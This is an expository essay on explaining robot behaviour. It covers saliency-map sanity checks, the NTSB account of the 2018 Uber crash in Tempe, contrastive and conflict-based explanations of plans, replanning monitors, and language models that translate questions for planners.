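In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested whether saliency maps depend on the trained model at all. In one test they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In another they trained a network on shuffled labels until it had memorised more than 95% of them, and compared its maps with those of a properly trained network.

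Plain gradients and Grad-CAM passed both tests. Guided Backpropagation, which discards negative gradients as it works back through the network, failed. Guided Grad-CAM, which Selvaraju and colleagues had proposed for sharper maps and which combines Guided Backpropagation with Grad-CAM, also failed. The maps from both failed methods hardly changed when the weights were randomised, and they resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines shapes without any training. An engineer who used either method on the washing-up liquid might see a crisp outline of the bottle whatever the network had learned.

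Later papers challenged the tests, but not the requirement that a map should depend on the model. *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps* (2021) reports that the outcome depends on the task. Guided Backpropagation and plain gradients both passed on images containing several objects, only one of which determined the label. *Investigating sanity checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) supports part of the original result, since every method that left the gradients unmodified responded to random weights.

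Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two objections to using the tests to rank methods:

- The tests reward noise. A map of random dots has no resemblance to any other map, so it scores well while explaining nothing.
- A partly randomised network keeps some of its old behaviour. If the untouched lower layers don't respond to the smooth surface of a lake, no layer above them can respond to it either, and a faithful map should leave the lake blank both times.

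In their own tests, they blurred parts of the image and recorded the effect on the output. Guided Backpropagation and LRP did better here than several methods that had outperformed them under randomisation. Some of these researchers helped invent LRP, so they had a stake in the outcome, but they prove the point about noise mathematically. *Reliable Explainability of Deep Learning Spatial-Spectral Classifiers for Improved Semantic Segmentation* (2025), a paper on driving scenes, adds that oversized networks can contain layers that contribute little, so some insensitivity to random weights is to be expected.

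For object detectors, the choice of detector may matter more than the choice of saliency method. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Methods Explaining Object Detectors*, Padmanabhan, Plöger and colleagues (2023) tried four methods on three detectors and scored by eye how much the saliency maps changed. All four methods scored 7 on one detector and 5 on another, but 1 or 5 on Faster R-CNN. The sample was only 15 images, and the paper is inconsistent about Faster R-CNN, reporting a failure in its captions but stating in its discussion that all methods pass. A manufacturer would still do well to run the test on its own detector instead of relying on a method's reputation.

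### Faithfulness on the road

Another way to test a map is to delete pixels in order of importance and record how quickly the model's score falls. If the map is faithful, the score falls quickly, leaving a small area under the curve. *Confidence-Controlled XAI Auditing for Pedestrian Detection under Domain Shift* (Florez-Zela, 2026) applied this test to D-RISE maps for 600 pedestrian detections, 300 each from the driving datasets PIE and JAAD.

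The maps for confident detections initially looked less faithful, partly because the area under the curve also depends on where the curve starts, and a strong detection has further to fall. The correlation between the area and the initial strength was 0.70 in PIE and 0.82 in JAAD. Florez-Zela therefore compared detections of similar strength. In the middle of the range, the maps were still less faithful in PIE than in JAAD, by 0.034 to 0.048 on areas that mostly averaged between 0.04 and 0.20. The detector and the explanation method were the same for both datasets, so a manufacturer can't assume that maps it has tested on one set of streets will be as faithful on another. The absolute values are somewhat uncertain, because the paper's text gives the largest share of pixels removed as 0.5 and its table gives 0.3.

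How a network is trained also affects how faithful its maps are. *Smaller is Better* (2025), a study of vehicle perception, compared three gradient-based methods on networks trained in different ways. Maps of ordinarily trained networks were consistently less faithful than maps of pruned networks, from which engineers have removed some of the connections. The paper concludes that after-the-fact explanations of ordinarily trained models are unreliable. The comparison doesn't establish that, because a less faithful map may still be good enough to find a particular fault. A map of a pruned network explains only that network, so a manufacturer that wanted to use the more faithful maps would have to install the pruned network in the car.

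### What the engineer can establish

When a robot fails because its perception model misread the scene, these methods can lead an engineer directly to the fault. Heydari, Said and colleagues (2026), in *Concept-based explanations of Segmentation and Detection models in Natural Disaster Management*, give an example from drones that search flooded areas for cars. They grouped the detector's training examples by the concepts that contributed to each detection and got four groups: white cars, dark cars, red ambulances and blurry cars. They could then compare any new detection with the nearest group.

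In one image, the detector labelled a roof window as a white car. A concept that the researchers identified as the side windows of white vehicles had contributed much more than usual, so the method flagged the detection as an outlier. An engineer who saw this would know to add pictures of roof windows to the training data. The researchers also tested whether the concepts mattered to the output by switching off filters on 100 validation samples. Switching them off in order of relevance changed the output far more than switching them off at random. However, the roof window is a single case and doesn't show how many mistakes the method would catch or how many false alarms it would raise.

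For the washing-up liquid, the engineer might find that covering the green cap in the image lowers the score for "carbonated drink" from 0.9 to 0.3, while covering the bottles beside it makes no difference. This establishes which inputs changed the score, but only for this model and this image. It doesn't explain why the robot was fetching a drink, since that was determined by other parts of the system.

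## Why must a robot's explanation cover more than its classifier?

If the robot mistakes washing-up liquid for a drink because of a green cap, the cap explains the classifier's label. Whether it also explains what the robot did depends on how the robot's other parts used that label. A small calculation shows how loosely the label and the action can be connected.

### The drink scene in numbers

Suppose the refrigerator has a camera inside, and the kitchen robot's detector estimates from its image the probability $p$ that one of the half-hidden objects is a can of carbonated drink. The pantry certainly has some. The robot's goal is to reach a can as quickly as possible. Looking in the refrigerator costs 20 seconds, plus another 50 to go on to the pantry if there is no can. Going straight to the pantry costs 50 seconds. All these numbers are invented. The expected costs are

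$$C_{\text{refrigerator}} = 20 + 50(1-p) \qquad\qquad C_{\text{pantry}} = 50$$

The two are equal at $p = 0.4$. Above that value the planner chooses the refrigerator, and below it the pantry.

| Detector's $p$ | Cost of looking | Expected cost, refrigerator first | Cost, pantry | Action |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 20 s | 25 s | 50 s | Refrigerator |
| 0.5 | 20 s | 45 s | 50 s | Refrigerator |
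| 0.3 | 20 s | 55 s | 50 s | Pantry |
| 0.3 | 10 s | 45 s | 50 s | Refrigerator |

The detector's output differs a good deal between the first two rows, but the robot does the same thing in both. A saliency map might mark a whole can in one image and only a strip of red metal behind a milk carton in the other.

In the last two rows the image, the network and the output are identical, so the explanation of the classifier is identical too. But the robot goes to the pantry in one case and to the refrigerator in the other, and the classifier's explanation can't account for that difference. The difference lies in the task model, where looking now takes less effort, perhaps because someone moved a chair out of the way.

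The detector's estimate was $p = 0.3$, and a look would have taken 20 seconds. The robot would have gone to the refrigerator if the estimate had been above 0.4 or if the look had taken less than 15 seconds. An engineer who considered only the detector might spend a week collecting training images when moving the chair would have been enough.

An explanation also needs to cover what the robot did earlier. Suppose the robot looks in the refrigerator, finds no can and drives on to the pantry. When it arrives after 70 seconds, its camera shows the same image as if it had gone there directly. The person can therefore learn why the trip took so long from the trace, but not from an explanation of the current image.

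### The Tempe crash

In this example a single number passes from the detector to the planner. A self-driving car has to label objects repeatedly, predict where each will go and plan around the predictions. On the evening of 18 March 2018, a test vehicle running Uber's automated driving system struck and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. The US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigated. Its final report, the NTSB's *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), reconstructs how the system labelled the woman and where it expected her to go:

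| Seconds before impact | Label | Predicted path |
|---|---|---|
| 5.6 | Vehicle | None |
| 5.2 | Other | Stationary |
| 4.2 | Vehicle | Stationary |
| 3.9 | Vehicle | Along the lane to the car's left |
| 3.8 to 2.7 | Vehicle and other, alternating | Stationary or along the left lane |
| 2.6 | Bicycle | Stationary |
| 2.5 | Bicycle | Along the left lane |
| 1.5 | Other | Stationary, partly in the car's lane |
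| 1.2 | Bicycle | In the car's lane, on a collision course |

"Other" was the label for an unknown object. The system never labelled the woman a pedestrian, and rules elsewhere in the software turned the wrong labels into wrong predictions of her path. Whenever the label changed, the system discarded her tracking history and treated her as a new object. It then predicted her path partly from a goal that it assigned according to the label. A vehicle or bicycle in a traffic lane normally got the goal of following the lane, while an unknown object got no goal and counted as stationary. Even when the label had held and some history was available, at 3.9 and 2.5 seconds before impact, the system expected her to travel along the left lane when she was walking across it.

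Even with the right label, the system would still have assigned no goal to a pedestrian away from a crosswalk. It could predict that such a person would cross, but only from their observed speed and direction, and only if it kept labelling them as a pedestrian.

At 1.2 seconds before impact the system recognised an emergency. Preventing the collision would have taken harder braking than its design allowed, so it delayed braking for one second to check the hazard and give the operator time to take over. Uber told investigators that this pause was meant to prevent violent manoeuvres after false alarms. The system then sounded an alert and planned a gradual slowdown. It was not designed to brake hard merely to soften a collision it couldn't prevent. It also limited deceleration to 7 m/s² and the rate of increase in deceleration to 5 m/s³. At that rate it needed 1.4 seconds to reach full permitted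 braking, so it could not have done so before impact even without the pause.

The car, a Volvo XC90, came with its own emergency braking, but this switched off whenever Uber's system was driving. The two systems' radars used the same frequencies, and the brake module could not prioritize between conflicting commands. Volvo later simulated 20 variations of the woman's movement with its own system active. The simulated car avoided her in 17 of them and slowed to below 10 mph in the other three, although the simulation assumed the sensors worked perfectly.

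That left the human operator, who was streaming a television show on her phone and looked down from about six seconds until about one second before the impact. The NTSB estimated that an attentive driver would have had two to four seconds to notice the pedestrian and respond. Fortune (2019) reported that Uber had recently reduced the crew of each test car from two people to one, while other companies, such as GM's Cruise affiliate, used two.

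The NTSB named the operator's failure to monitor the road and the system as the probable cause. The contributing factors it listed included Uber's poor risk assessment and oversight of its operators, the woman's crossing outside a crosswalk while impaired by drugs, and Arizona's weak supervision of such tests.

A saliency map could have clarified one step in this sequence. After the first radar detection, the labels came from lidar, so the map would have had to show which laser points supported each label. It might have shown that "bicycle" was based on points from the wheels. A map of the forward camera's image could have shown the woman only in about the last two seconds before the impact, because she was not visible in the recording until then.

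This link needed explaining. In one passage, the NTSB attributes the missing "pedestrian" label to the absence of a crosswalk and a design that did not account for jaywalkers. In another, it cites the general difficulty of identifying objects. Evidence from inside the classifier might have helped to decide between these explanations.

No saliency map could have shown that the software discarded the pedestrian's tracking history, that it predicted bicycles would follow the lane, that it waited a second before responding, that Volvo's automatic emergency braking was off or that the operator was looking at her phone. The investigators learned these things from logs, replayed sensor data, cabin video, phone records and Uber's account of the design. The NTSB's *Vehicle Automation Report* notes that the system reported no sensor or system failures during the trip, so a search for faults would not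 have revealed these things either.

### A true reason that doesn't answer the question

The Tempe investigators were experts who had months to work. For someone at home with a robot, an explanation of the classifier can be true and still fail to answer their question. *A Framework of Explanation Generation toward Reliable Autonomous Robots* (Sakai, Miyazawa and colleagues, 2021) describes a person who puts a shirt in the washing machine and asks a robot to wash it. The robot takes the shirt out unwashed. When the person asks why, it replies, "Because the shirt was in the washing machine." That is the basis for its action, but the person wanted to hear that soaking the shirt in warm water first makes the dirt easier to remove.

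An answer of this kind has to cover the steps between the present state and the goal. Sakai and colleagues define an explanation $E$ as a set of state-action pairs, such as "shirt in the machine, take it out", and look for the smallest set that satisfies

$$P(\text{Reach}(s_{\text{target}}) \mid E) > \alpha$$

Here $s_{\text{target}}$ is the goal state, a clean shirt, and $\alpha$ is the level of understanding the person needs. In other words, the robot should mention as few steps as possible while still letting the person see how it will reach the goal. The researchers admit that nobody has a clear way to measure this probability, so they use an approximation.

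Sakai and Nagai go further and exclude from their survey methods that present the basis of a model's judgement, which they consider useful "only for debugging the model". Their example is a medical classifier that diagnoses influenza. If the explanation is joint pain, people accept it because it agrees with what they already believe. If the explanation is a scraped knee, no sensible adult will be convinced, even if the scraped knee really was an important basis for the diagnosis. The second explanation is more useful to an engineer, though, because it exposes a fault in the classifier.

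Sakai and Nagai call this kind of explanation data-driven and contrast it with the goal-driven kind that people need from a robot. They set out four requirements for a robot that can give it:

1. The robot has a decision-making space that people can interpret. Its states and actions are things a person would recognise, such as "at the refrigerator" and "look inside".
2. It estimates the person's own decision-making space and way of planning. The person may be assuming, for example, that looking in the refrigerator takes no time.
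3. It works out which information the person needs in order to follow its plan. In the drink scene this could be the 20 seconds and the low chance of finding a can.
4. It puts this information into words or pictures.

Meeting the second and third requirements together amounts to model reconciliation, which means correcting the person's model of the task until the robot's plan makes sense in it. Sakai and Nagai think it is very difficult to estimate completely how someone else plans, but they use an example to show why a robot needs such an estimate. An adult can simply be told to open the front door, but a toddler whose parents always open it may first have to learn that it needs a key. The first requirement is also hard to meet, because people who write the states and rules by hand can't foresee every situation. Sakai and Nagai would therefore prefer robots to learn a model of the world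 from their own experience.

Their requirements don't list explaining perception separately, but the first one involves it. As they acknowledge, a learned model of the world is interpretable only if the robot can convert what it observes into a form people understand. If the robot's state contains "no can in the refrigerator", the person may well ask how the robot knows.

Explanations of a robot's perception are useful for more than debugging. In the household study by Wachowiak and colleagues, participants who had no robot to debug rated questions about perception among the more important ones. A sentence such as "the camera showed an empty shelf" can help an ordinary user, though a coloured map of the network's gradients probably won't.

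### Sequence, algorithm and environment

Baier and colleagues start from the structure of sequential decision-making, in which each choice depends on earlier ones and on the states the agent expects to reach later. Applying a feature-attribution method to a policy network may show which features influenced an action, but not how the action serves the long-term objective or how the agent expects to deal with its consequences.

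The overview therefore lists three things that an explanation of sequential decisions may have to cover. Each of them has a counterpart in the Tempe crash:

- **The decision sequence and what influenced it.** This includes the actions, the states and the goals, past and future. In Tempe, it would cover the changing predictions and the plan, made 1.5 seconds before impact, to steer around the woman on the right, which was no longer possible 0.3 seconds later.
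- **The algorithm.** This is how the planner or learning method works. The discarded tracking history and the one-second pause belong here.
- **The environment.** Baier and colleagues include the agent's model of the world, the way it perceives and interprets its surroundings, and any mismatch between its model and reality. The changing labels belong here, and so does the assumption that pedestrians have no goal of crossing away from a crosswalk.

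In this scheme, an explanation of the classifier covers part of one item. The scheme also exposes a problem that no method for explaining classifiers addresses. Baier and colleagues ask how an agent can explain events that its model did not capture, and they leave the question open. Uber's software could not assign anyone the goal of jaywalking, so an explanation built from its own concepts could have described a bicycle that failed to follow its lane, but not a person who had decided to cross.

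Explaining each action in a sequence separately misses how the actions fit together. Baier, Keane and colleagues make this criticism of many existing methods in *Explainable AI for Sequential Decision Making*, a report on a seminar held in September 2024. They add that other methods summarise a whole policy, often at too high a level to be helpful.

The operator's phone and Uber's decision to halve the crew still don't fit comfortably under any of the three items, although the NTSB gave great weight to both. An explanation of everything the driving system did would have covered much more than its classifier, but it would still not have explained the accident.

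### When perception is the whole cause

Someone who works on perception models could object that an explanation need not cover the planner when perception alone is at fault. Suppose the can stands at the front of the refrigerator shelf, but its label faces the wall and the detector gives $p = 0.3$. The times in the task model are correct and the planner calculates properly, but the robot goes to the pantry and takes 50 seconds instead of 20. Raising $p$ to 0.9 would change the action, and nothing else needs repair. An explanation that included the times the planner used would be accurate, but it would distract the engineer from the detector.

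The Tempe crash gives some support to this reply. If the system had consistently classified the woman as a pedestrian, it might have predicted her path from her movement, even with its assumption about crosswalks. Uber later simulated the crash with software from September 2018. According to Uber, this version recognised her as a pedestrian 4.5 seconds before the original impact time, predicted that she would cross, began braking more than 4 seconds before that time and prevented the crash.

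However, Uber had changed its system by then. It told the NTSB that the system now kept an object's tracking history when its label changed, could assign pedestrians the goal of crossing anywhere, and no longer paused before emergency braking. The simulation therefore can't show that the right label alone would have been enough. Even with the same wrong labels, an attentive operator could probably have stopped the car, and Volvo's own braking system might have done so.

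The reply is correct about both the hidden can and the washing-up liquid. But in each case the engineer can blame the perception model only after checking that the plan and the costs were sound, and the classifier's explanation covers neither. The engineer has to find the responsible component before explaining it, and that requires a record of the whole robot.

### The three fields compared

Sakai and colleagues note that most planning research explains symbolic planners, which work with named facts and actions, and that its methods are hard to apply to agents that learn for themselves. They find that the reinforcement learning methods they review make a policy more transparent but don't explain how the agent will get from its current state to the goal. The table shows what each field usually explains and what information it has available.

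| | Explanation of perception models | XAIP | XRL |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Object explained** | A label, box or map computed from sensor data | A plan, the planning algorithm or the task model | One action, a whole policy or the training behind it |
| **Time span** | Usually one image or scan | From the present state to the goal | From one step to all expected future reward, and back into training |
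| **Typical question** | "Why did you take this for a drink?" | "Why the pantry and not the refrigerator?" | "Why did you close the gripper now?" |
| **Available evidence** | The input, the output, the network's internal values and the effect of changing the input | Preconditions, effects, costs and goals, the planner's search and alternative plans | The policy or Q-values, the reward function and recorded or simulated experience, often without a readable task model |

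## How can a robot justify one plan over another?

A planner's task model already contains most of the material for an explanation, so the hard part is choosing what to include. Fox and colleagues list six questions that people might ask about a plan. The table applies them to a robot that has to put a cup into a closed refrigerator.

| Question | In the kitchen | What the answer needs |
|---|---|---|
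| Why did you do that? | "Why did you open the door?" | The later action or goal that this action makes possible |
| Why didn't you do something else? | "Why not pick up the cup first?" | A plan that includes the alternative, and what is wrong with it |
| Why is your way better? | "Why is opening the door first quicker?" | Both plans, measured in the same way |
| Why can't you do that? | "Why can't you open the door now?" | A missing precondition, or evidence that no plan exists |
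| Why do you need to replan? | "Why have you stopped?" | The fact the plan relied on that has changed |
| Why don't you need to replan? | "I moved a plate. Doesn't that matter?" | Evidence that the rest of the plan still works |

"Because it brought me closer to the goal" is a true reply to the first question, but Fox and colleagues dismiss it as obvious. People ask because they think the robot knows something they don't, and they already assume it is pursuing its goal. The reply is no better for the other questions, because it doesn't mention the alternative or the measure, explain why the robot can't do something, or say what has changed since the robot made its plan.

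### The cup and the refrigerator

The robot has one gripper. At the start the cup is on the counter, the door is closed and the gripper is free. The task model contains four actions:

| Action | Preconditions | Makes true | Makes false |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open the door | Door closed, gripper free | Door open | Door closed |
| Pick up the cup | Cup on counter, gripper free | Cup in gripper | Cup on counter, gripper free |
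| Put the cup down | Cup in gripper | Cup on counter, gripper free | Cup in gripper |
| Put the cup in | Cup in gripper, door open | Cup in refrigerator, gripper free | Cup in gripper |

The planner returns a plan of three actions: open the door, pick up the cup, put it in. Causal links hold this plan together. A causal link runs from an action that makes a fact true to a later action that needs the fact:

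$$\text{open} \xrightarrow{\ \text{door open}\ } \text{put in} \qquad\qquad \text{pick up} \xrightarrow{\ \text{cup in gripper}\ } \text{put in}$$

The robot can use the first link to answer "Why did you open the door?" by saying that it couldn't put the cup in otherwise. Another link explains why it opened the door before picking up the cup. Opening the door requires a free gripper, which the robot has at the start but would lose by picking up the cup.

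A person can see the links in a plan this short without help, but they are harder to spot when the linked actions are far apart. Fox and colleagues mention an electricity-network planner that reversed the current through a transformer early in the afternoon because the network would be too heavily loaded to reconfigure during the evening peak.

The planner's programmer could instead explain the choice with the estimates that many planners use to compare actions, which predict how many more actions the goal will take. A common estimate ignores everything in the "makes false" column. After the robot opens the door, the estimate is 2, which is correct. After it picks up the cup, the estimate is 3: put the cup down, open the door, put the cup in. The true number is 4, because the robot has to pick the cup up again, but the estimate treats the cup as still in the gripper after the robot has put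 it down. The programmer can see that the planner chose to open the door because 2 is less than 3, but the person in the kitchen can't learn anything about doors or grippers from these numbers. Fox and colleagues therefore don't accept a difference in such estimates as an explanation unless someone translates it into terms that are more informative for the user.

### Planning with the person's alternative

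To answer "Why not pick up the cup first?", the robot can have the planner try it. One way is to add a new fact, "the cup has been picked up", as an effect of picking up the cup and a precondition of opening the door. The planner then has to find a plan that meets the extra condition:

1. Pick up the cup.
2. Put the cup down.
3. Open the door.
4. Pick up the cup.
5. Put the cup in.

The robot can now reply that if it picked up the cup first, it would have to put it down again to open the door, so the plan would take five actions instead of three. Four actions would not be enough, because while the door is closed, a robot holding the cup in its only gripper can do nothing except put the cup down.

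This explanation is contrastive because it compares the robot's choice with an alternative the person named. The comparison depends on what one measures. If the person cares only about how long the door stays open, the two plans are equally good, since both end with the same three actions. Fox and colleagues think it is usually enough to show that the robot's plan is no worse than the person's.

Krarup, Krivic and colleagues (2021), in *Contrastive Explanations of Plans Through Model Restrictions*, turned the idea into a general method. They write the task model as $\Pi$ and the condition implied by the person's question as $\phi$. From these they build a restricted model, $\Pi \times \phi$, whose plans are all plans for $\Pi$ that also satisfy $\phi$. If the question is why the plan doesn't contain an action $a$, they add a fact $\text{done}(a)$ to the effects of $a$ and to the goal $G$:

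$$G' = G \cup \{\text{done}(a)\}$$

The restricted model is in PDDL2.1, a standard language for task models with durations, so the original planner can solve it without modification. The person sees both plans side by side and can add another condition to either model.

Such a conversation can take several rounds. Fox and colleagues give an example in which a plan for two planetary rovers takes 53 units of time. They first ask why Rover 0 collected a rock sample. When they forbid this, Rover 1 does everything and the plan takes 63 units. They then ask why Rover 1 does everything, and require Rover 0 to take part. The planner returns the same plan with one pointless drive by Rover 0 added. Finally, they require Rover 0 to achieve one of the goals without collecting the rock, and the planner finds no plan.

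The underlying reason is that Rover 0 can't reach the soil sample, and only Rover 1 has a camera suited to the photograph. Fox and colleagues take this reason from the problem description. The new plans had narrowed the search for it, but it doesn't appear in any of them.

These comparisons justify a plan without describing how the planner found it. The planner may never have considered picking up the cup first until the person asked. Krarup and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can't directly address questions about the planning process.

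### When the planner undoes the suggestion

In the five-action plan, the robot follows the person's suggestion and then reverses it with its second action. The reversal is informative here because the robot has no other option. But in a larger task, a planner may undo a suggestion just because that is the easiest way back to its original plan. The person then learns little about what the suggestion could have achieved.

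Fox and colleagues consider forbidding the planner to return to the state in which the person intervened. In the cup scene, this would leave no plan. If the kitchen also had a table, the planner could get round the ban. The robot would pick up the cup, put it on the table, open the door and carry on as before, without returning to the starting state. In such a case, Fox and colleagues suggest reporting the costs of both plans and letting the person insert further actions.

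Krarup and colleagues found the same problem in a warehouse where two robots, Tom and Jerry, move pallets. A robot has to set up a shelf before a pallet can go on it. The original plan takes 20 minutes. When a user asks why Tom doesn't set up shelf 4, the planner produces a 23-minute plan in which Tom makes a detour to set it up, but neither robot uses it.

Krarup and colleagues then tried a stricter condition, that the suggested action must contribute to a goal through a chain of causes. In the new plan, which takes 29 minutes, Tom unloads a pallet onto shelf 4 and immediately picks it up again. The set-up is now formally necessary, since Tom couldn't unload the pallet there without it, but the robots would do better to skip all three actions. Krarup and colleagues leave it to future work to guarantee that a plan uses a suggestion purposefully. They also doubt that people always want this,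 since a person may only be checking whether the plan has room for something extra.

### What people ask about plans

Krarup and colleagues showed 15 people videos of plans in three settings to find out which questions such a system should handle. Of the 168 questions the participants asked, 157 began with "why". In the household study by Wachowiak and colleagues, fewer than one in ten were why-questions. Krarup's participants probably asked a larger share of why-questions because they were familiar with the task model and had a complete plan in front of them, so they had little need to ask what the robot could do or what was in the house.

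The researchers fitted 151 of the questions into seven forms and wrote a method for each. The most common form, with 75 questions, asked why the plan contained a certain action. The alternative in this case is to leave the action out. Another 35 asked why the robot took one action rather than another at a particular moment, and 17 asked why an action was missing. The rest concerned order and timing.

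Twenty other people then used the system to understand the warehouse plan. All of them could ask questions and see the resulting plans, but only half saw the differences highlighted and the costs compared. That half gave a median rating of 4 out of 5 for satisfaction with the explanations, compared with 3 for the others. The study supports adding these comparisons, but it can't show how much contrastive plans help, because both groups had them. It also measured satisfaction rather than understanding. Several participants wanted to see more than two plans side by side, and one expected "an argument for the usage of one thing over anything else".

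In tests by Krarup and colleagues, the planner usually found a new plan quickly. It solved 754 of 840 computer-generated restricted problems within the time limit, which was three minutes for all but one of the original problems. For each original problem, the median extra time to a first plan was under four seconds.

Some of the restricted problems led to better plans than the original ones. In one logistics problem, replacing a single action shortened the plan by a third, from 256 to 171 units of time. A planner that doesn't guarantee the best plan can miss a good one, then happen to find it when given an extra condition. The right answer to "Why didn't you do something else?" is then that the person's idea is better. Answers that favour the robot's plan can also be wrong, because a planner that finds only a longer plan for the person's alternative may have missed a shorter one.

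### When no plan exists

The question "Why can't you open the door now?" is easy to answer if a precondition is unmet, for example because the gripper is holding the cup. Programs that check plans against a task model already report such failures. It is harder to explain why an action that is possible now would make the goal unreachable, or why no plan exists for a task.

Fox and colleagues suggest using model checkers, programs that test whether a claim holds in every state a system can reach. The engineer gives the model checker the claim that the goal never becomes true. Any counterexample it finds is a plan, and if it confirms the claim, no plan exists. But the evidence that no plan exists is an exhaustive search through the states, which they call extremely challenging to turn into a short argument.

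Often a task has no plan because the person wants too much at once. *A New Approach to Plan-Space Explanation* (Eifler et al., 2020) explains such cases through conflicts between goals. Suppose guests arrive in ten minutes and the robot has three jobs. Putting the cup away takes two minutes, wiping the table five, and taking out the rubbish six, so all three would take 13 minutes. The robot has time for the cup and either of the other jobs, but the table and the rubbish together take 11 minutes. These two goals form a minimal unsolvable set, meaning that no plan achieves every goal in the set, but if the person drops any one of them, some plan achieves the rest. The robot can say that it has time for the table or the rubbish but not both. Mentioning the cup would be misleading, since skipping it wouldn't resolve the conflict.

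This kind of answer covers all possible plans, whereas Krarup's method presents one alternative that may not be the best. However, it can require a lot of computation, because the number of conflicts can grow exponentially with the number of goals.

The goals can also include conditions on how the robot does its work. A follow-up, *Plan-Space Explanation via Plan-Property Dependencies* (Eifler et al.), introduced much faster algorithms and added conditions on what happens over time, such as delivering one package before another. *Iterative Planning with Plan-Space Explanations* (Eifler and Hoffmann, 2020) presented a tool built around the method and demonstrated it with two delivery trucks that have little fuel. The person can ask why the plan doesn't keep the red truck off a certain road, and the tool answers that the truck could then no longer deliver packages 0 and 2. With 11 such wishes,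 the example had ten minimal conflicts.

Eifler and Hoffmann tried the tool on six planning researchers, who had to find the plan that fulfilled the most valuable wishes. The three who could ask questions all reached 9 points out of 14, after about six attempts on average. Of the three who couldn't, one gave up early, and the other two averaged 8.5 points and used all ten attempts. Six participants are too few to support a firm conclusion, but Eifler, Brandao and colleagues (2022), in *Evaluating Plan-Property Dependencies*, repeated the comparison with 100 online participants in each of three settings. People with access to the explanations found better trade-offs between the goals. This is stronger evidence than a satisfaction rating because it measures what people managed to do with the explanations.

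### Why the robot replans, and why it doesn't

Questions about replanning arise while the robot is acting. To answer them, it has to know which facts the rest of its plan depends on. Fox and colleagues describe how ROSPlan, a software framework that connects planners to robots, keeps track of some of these facts:

1. ROSPlan collects the preconditions of all the actions in the plan.
2. It keeps those that are static, which means that no action in the task model changes them. An example is that two places are connected. These facts, together with the objects they mention, form a filter.
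3. It compares every change in the robot's knowledge with the filter and alerts the planner if something in the filter has changed.

In one example, an underwater vehicle was inspecting a structure. About 215 seconds into the plan, it observed that two waypoints were not connected. The plan needed that connection at 401 seconds. The filter detected the change about three minutes before the plan would have failed, and its output explained the problem by identifying the fact that had changed and the later action that was now impossible.

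A filter of static facts would not detect someone shutting the refrigerator while the robot picks up the cup, because the robot's own actions change the door's position. The robot also has to monitor its causal links to detect this. Putting the cup in depends on "door open", which must stay true from when the robot opens the door until the cup is inside.

The same record can explain why a change doesn't matter. If someone moves a plate and no remaining action depends on where the plate is, the robot can say so and continue. For a delay, the robot has to calculate how much time it can spare. If the cup has to be in the refrigerator within 60 seconds and the plan takes 40, the robot can lose up to 20 seconds before it needs a new plan. Fox and colleagues point to research on temporal networks, which represent the time limits between actions and can be used to check whether a delay makes a plan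 invalid.

### Time, continuous quantities and uncertainty

When a plan includes times, people can also ask why an action happens when it does. In the warehouse, Tom sets up shelf 1 eight minutes into the plan, long before Jerry brings a pallet. Krarup and colleagues ask why he doesn't do it at least eight minutes later. In the new plan, Tom starts at minute 17, and Jerry has to wait because Tom is blocking the way to the shelf. The delivery finishes 7.5 minutes later than in the original plan. A list of preconditions and effects without times could not have shown this delay.

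Continuous quantities cause a more basic difficulty. *Explainable Planning for Hybrid Systems*, Sarwar's 2025 doctoral thesis, deals with systems in which quantities such as speed or a water level change continuously between separate decisions. Planning for such systems is undecidable in general, so no algorithm can always determine whether a plan exists. If the planner returns nothing, the person doesn't know whether the task is impossible or the planner missed a solution. Sarwar partly addresses this by checking which states the system can reach within a set bound, which can rule out plans up to that bound.

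To explain why a task is unsolvable, Sarwar also looks for waypoints that every route to the goal must pass through. Suppose one route to the refrigerator runs through the hall, the lounge and the kitchen, and another through the hall, the dining room and the kitchen. The longest sequence of places common to both is hall, kitchen, refrigerator. The program can then check these waypoints to find where the robot gets stuck. Telling the person that the robot can't get into the kitchen is more useful than telling them only that it found no plan.

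When outcomes are uncertain, each alternative has a range of possible costs. In the earlier drink scene, looking in the refrigerator first was the better choice when the chance of finding a can there was 50%. But half of these trips take longer than going straight to the pantry, and a person who watches one of them may conclude that the robot chose badly. The robot's explanation has to include the probability and its source. In 2017, Fox and colleagues left open the question of how a robot could explain which of its observations during execution had led the planner to a particular choice.

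### Language models as translators

The methods described so far require questions in a formal language or from a menu. *Exploring Plan Space through Conversation* (Fouilhé, Eifler and colleagues, 2026) puts a large language model between the person and the planning software. The language model classifies the question, matches the goals the person mentions to goals defined in the system, and puts the computed answer into words. Separate algorithms do the planning and find the conflicts. If a person asks how to find time to cook dinner, the conflict algorithm might return the set {sports match}, and the language model would turn this into a sentence telling them they need to cancel the match.

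The researchers tested the system with 131 people, who had 15 minutes to plan a family's afternoon. The task had 19 possible goals, with 224 conflicts between them. About half the people chatted with the language model, and the others picked questions from a menu and received answers in fixed phrases. The chat group found the explanations significantly more helpful, but their plans were not significantly better, averaging 20.8 points out of 27, compared with 20.5 for the menu group.

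A translation error can produce a fluent answer to the wrong question. Fouilhé and colleagues checked 100 questions by hand and found that the model had interpreted 91 correctly. Some of the errors were serious for an explanation system because the model misclassified a new question as a follow-up and passed it on to be answered without the required computation. The researchers did not measure whether the final wording matched the computed answer, and they had switched off the component that translates new goals so that everyone would work on the same task.

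Translating new goals may be especially difficult in a real home, where a robot would have to list a great many facts about the initial state. *Which LLM is Best for Translating Natural Language Goals to PDDL* (2026) compares six language models on this translation task and reports that accuracy fell significantly when the problem file listed many such facts. The prompt also told the models to reply that a goal "cannot be expressed" if the planning language or the available objects didn't allow it. A robot also needs to be able to say when it can't express a person's question, because otherwise it would answer a similar question that the person didn't ask.

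### What the task model leaves out

Suppose the robot could push the refrigerator door open with its elbow while holding the cup. Picking up the cup first would then take three actions, just like the original plan. But the task model doesn't include this use of the elbow, so when the person asks why the robot doesn't pick up the cup first, it still replies that this would take five actions. The planner has reasoned correctly from the task model, but its answer is false in this kitchen.

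Krarup and colleagues check each new plan against the original task model, which can't reveal errors in the model itself. The person can't correct the model by asking more questions, because each question adds a condition that can rule out plans but can't add an action to it. Questions must also use the names of actions and objects already in the model, so "Why don't you use your elbow?" has no formal translation.

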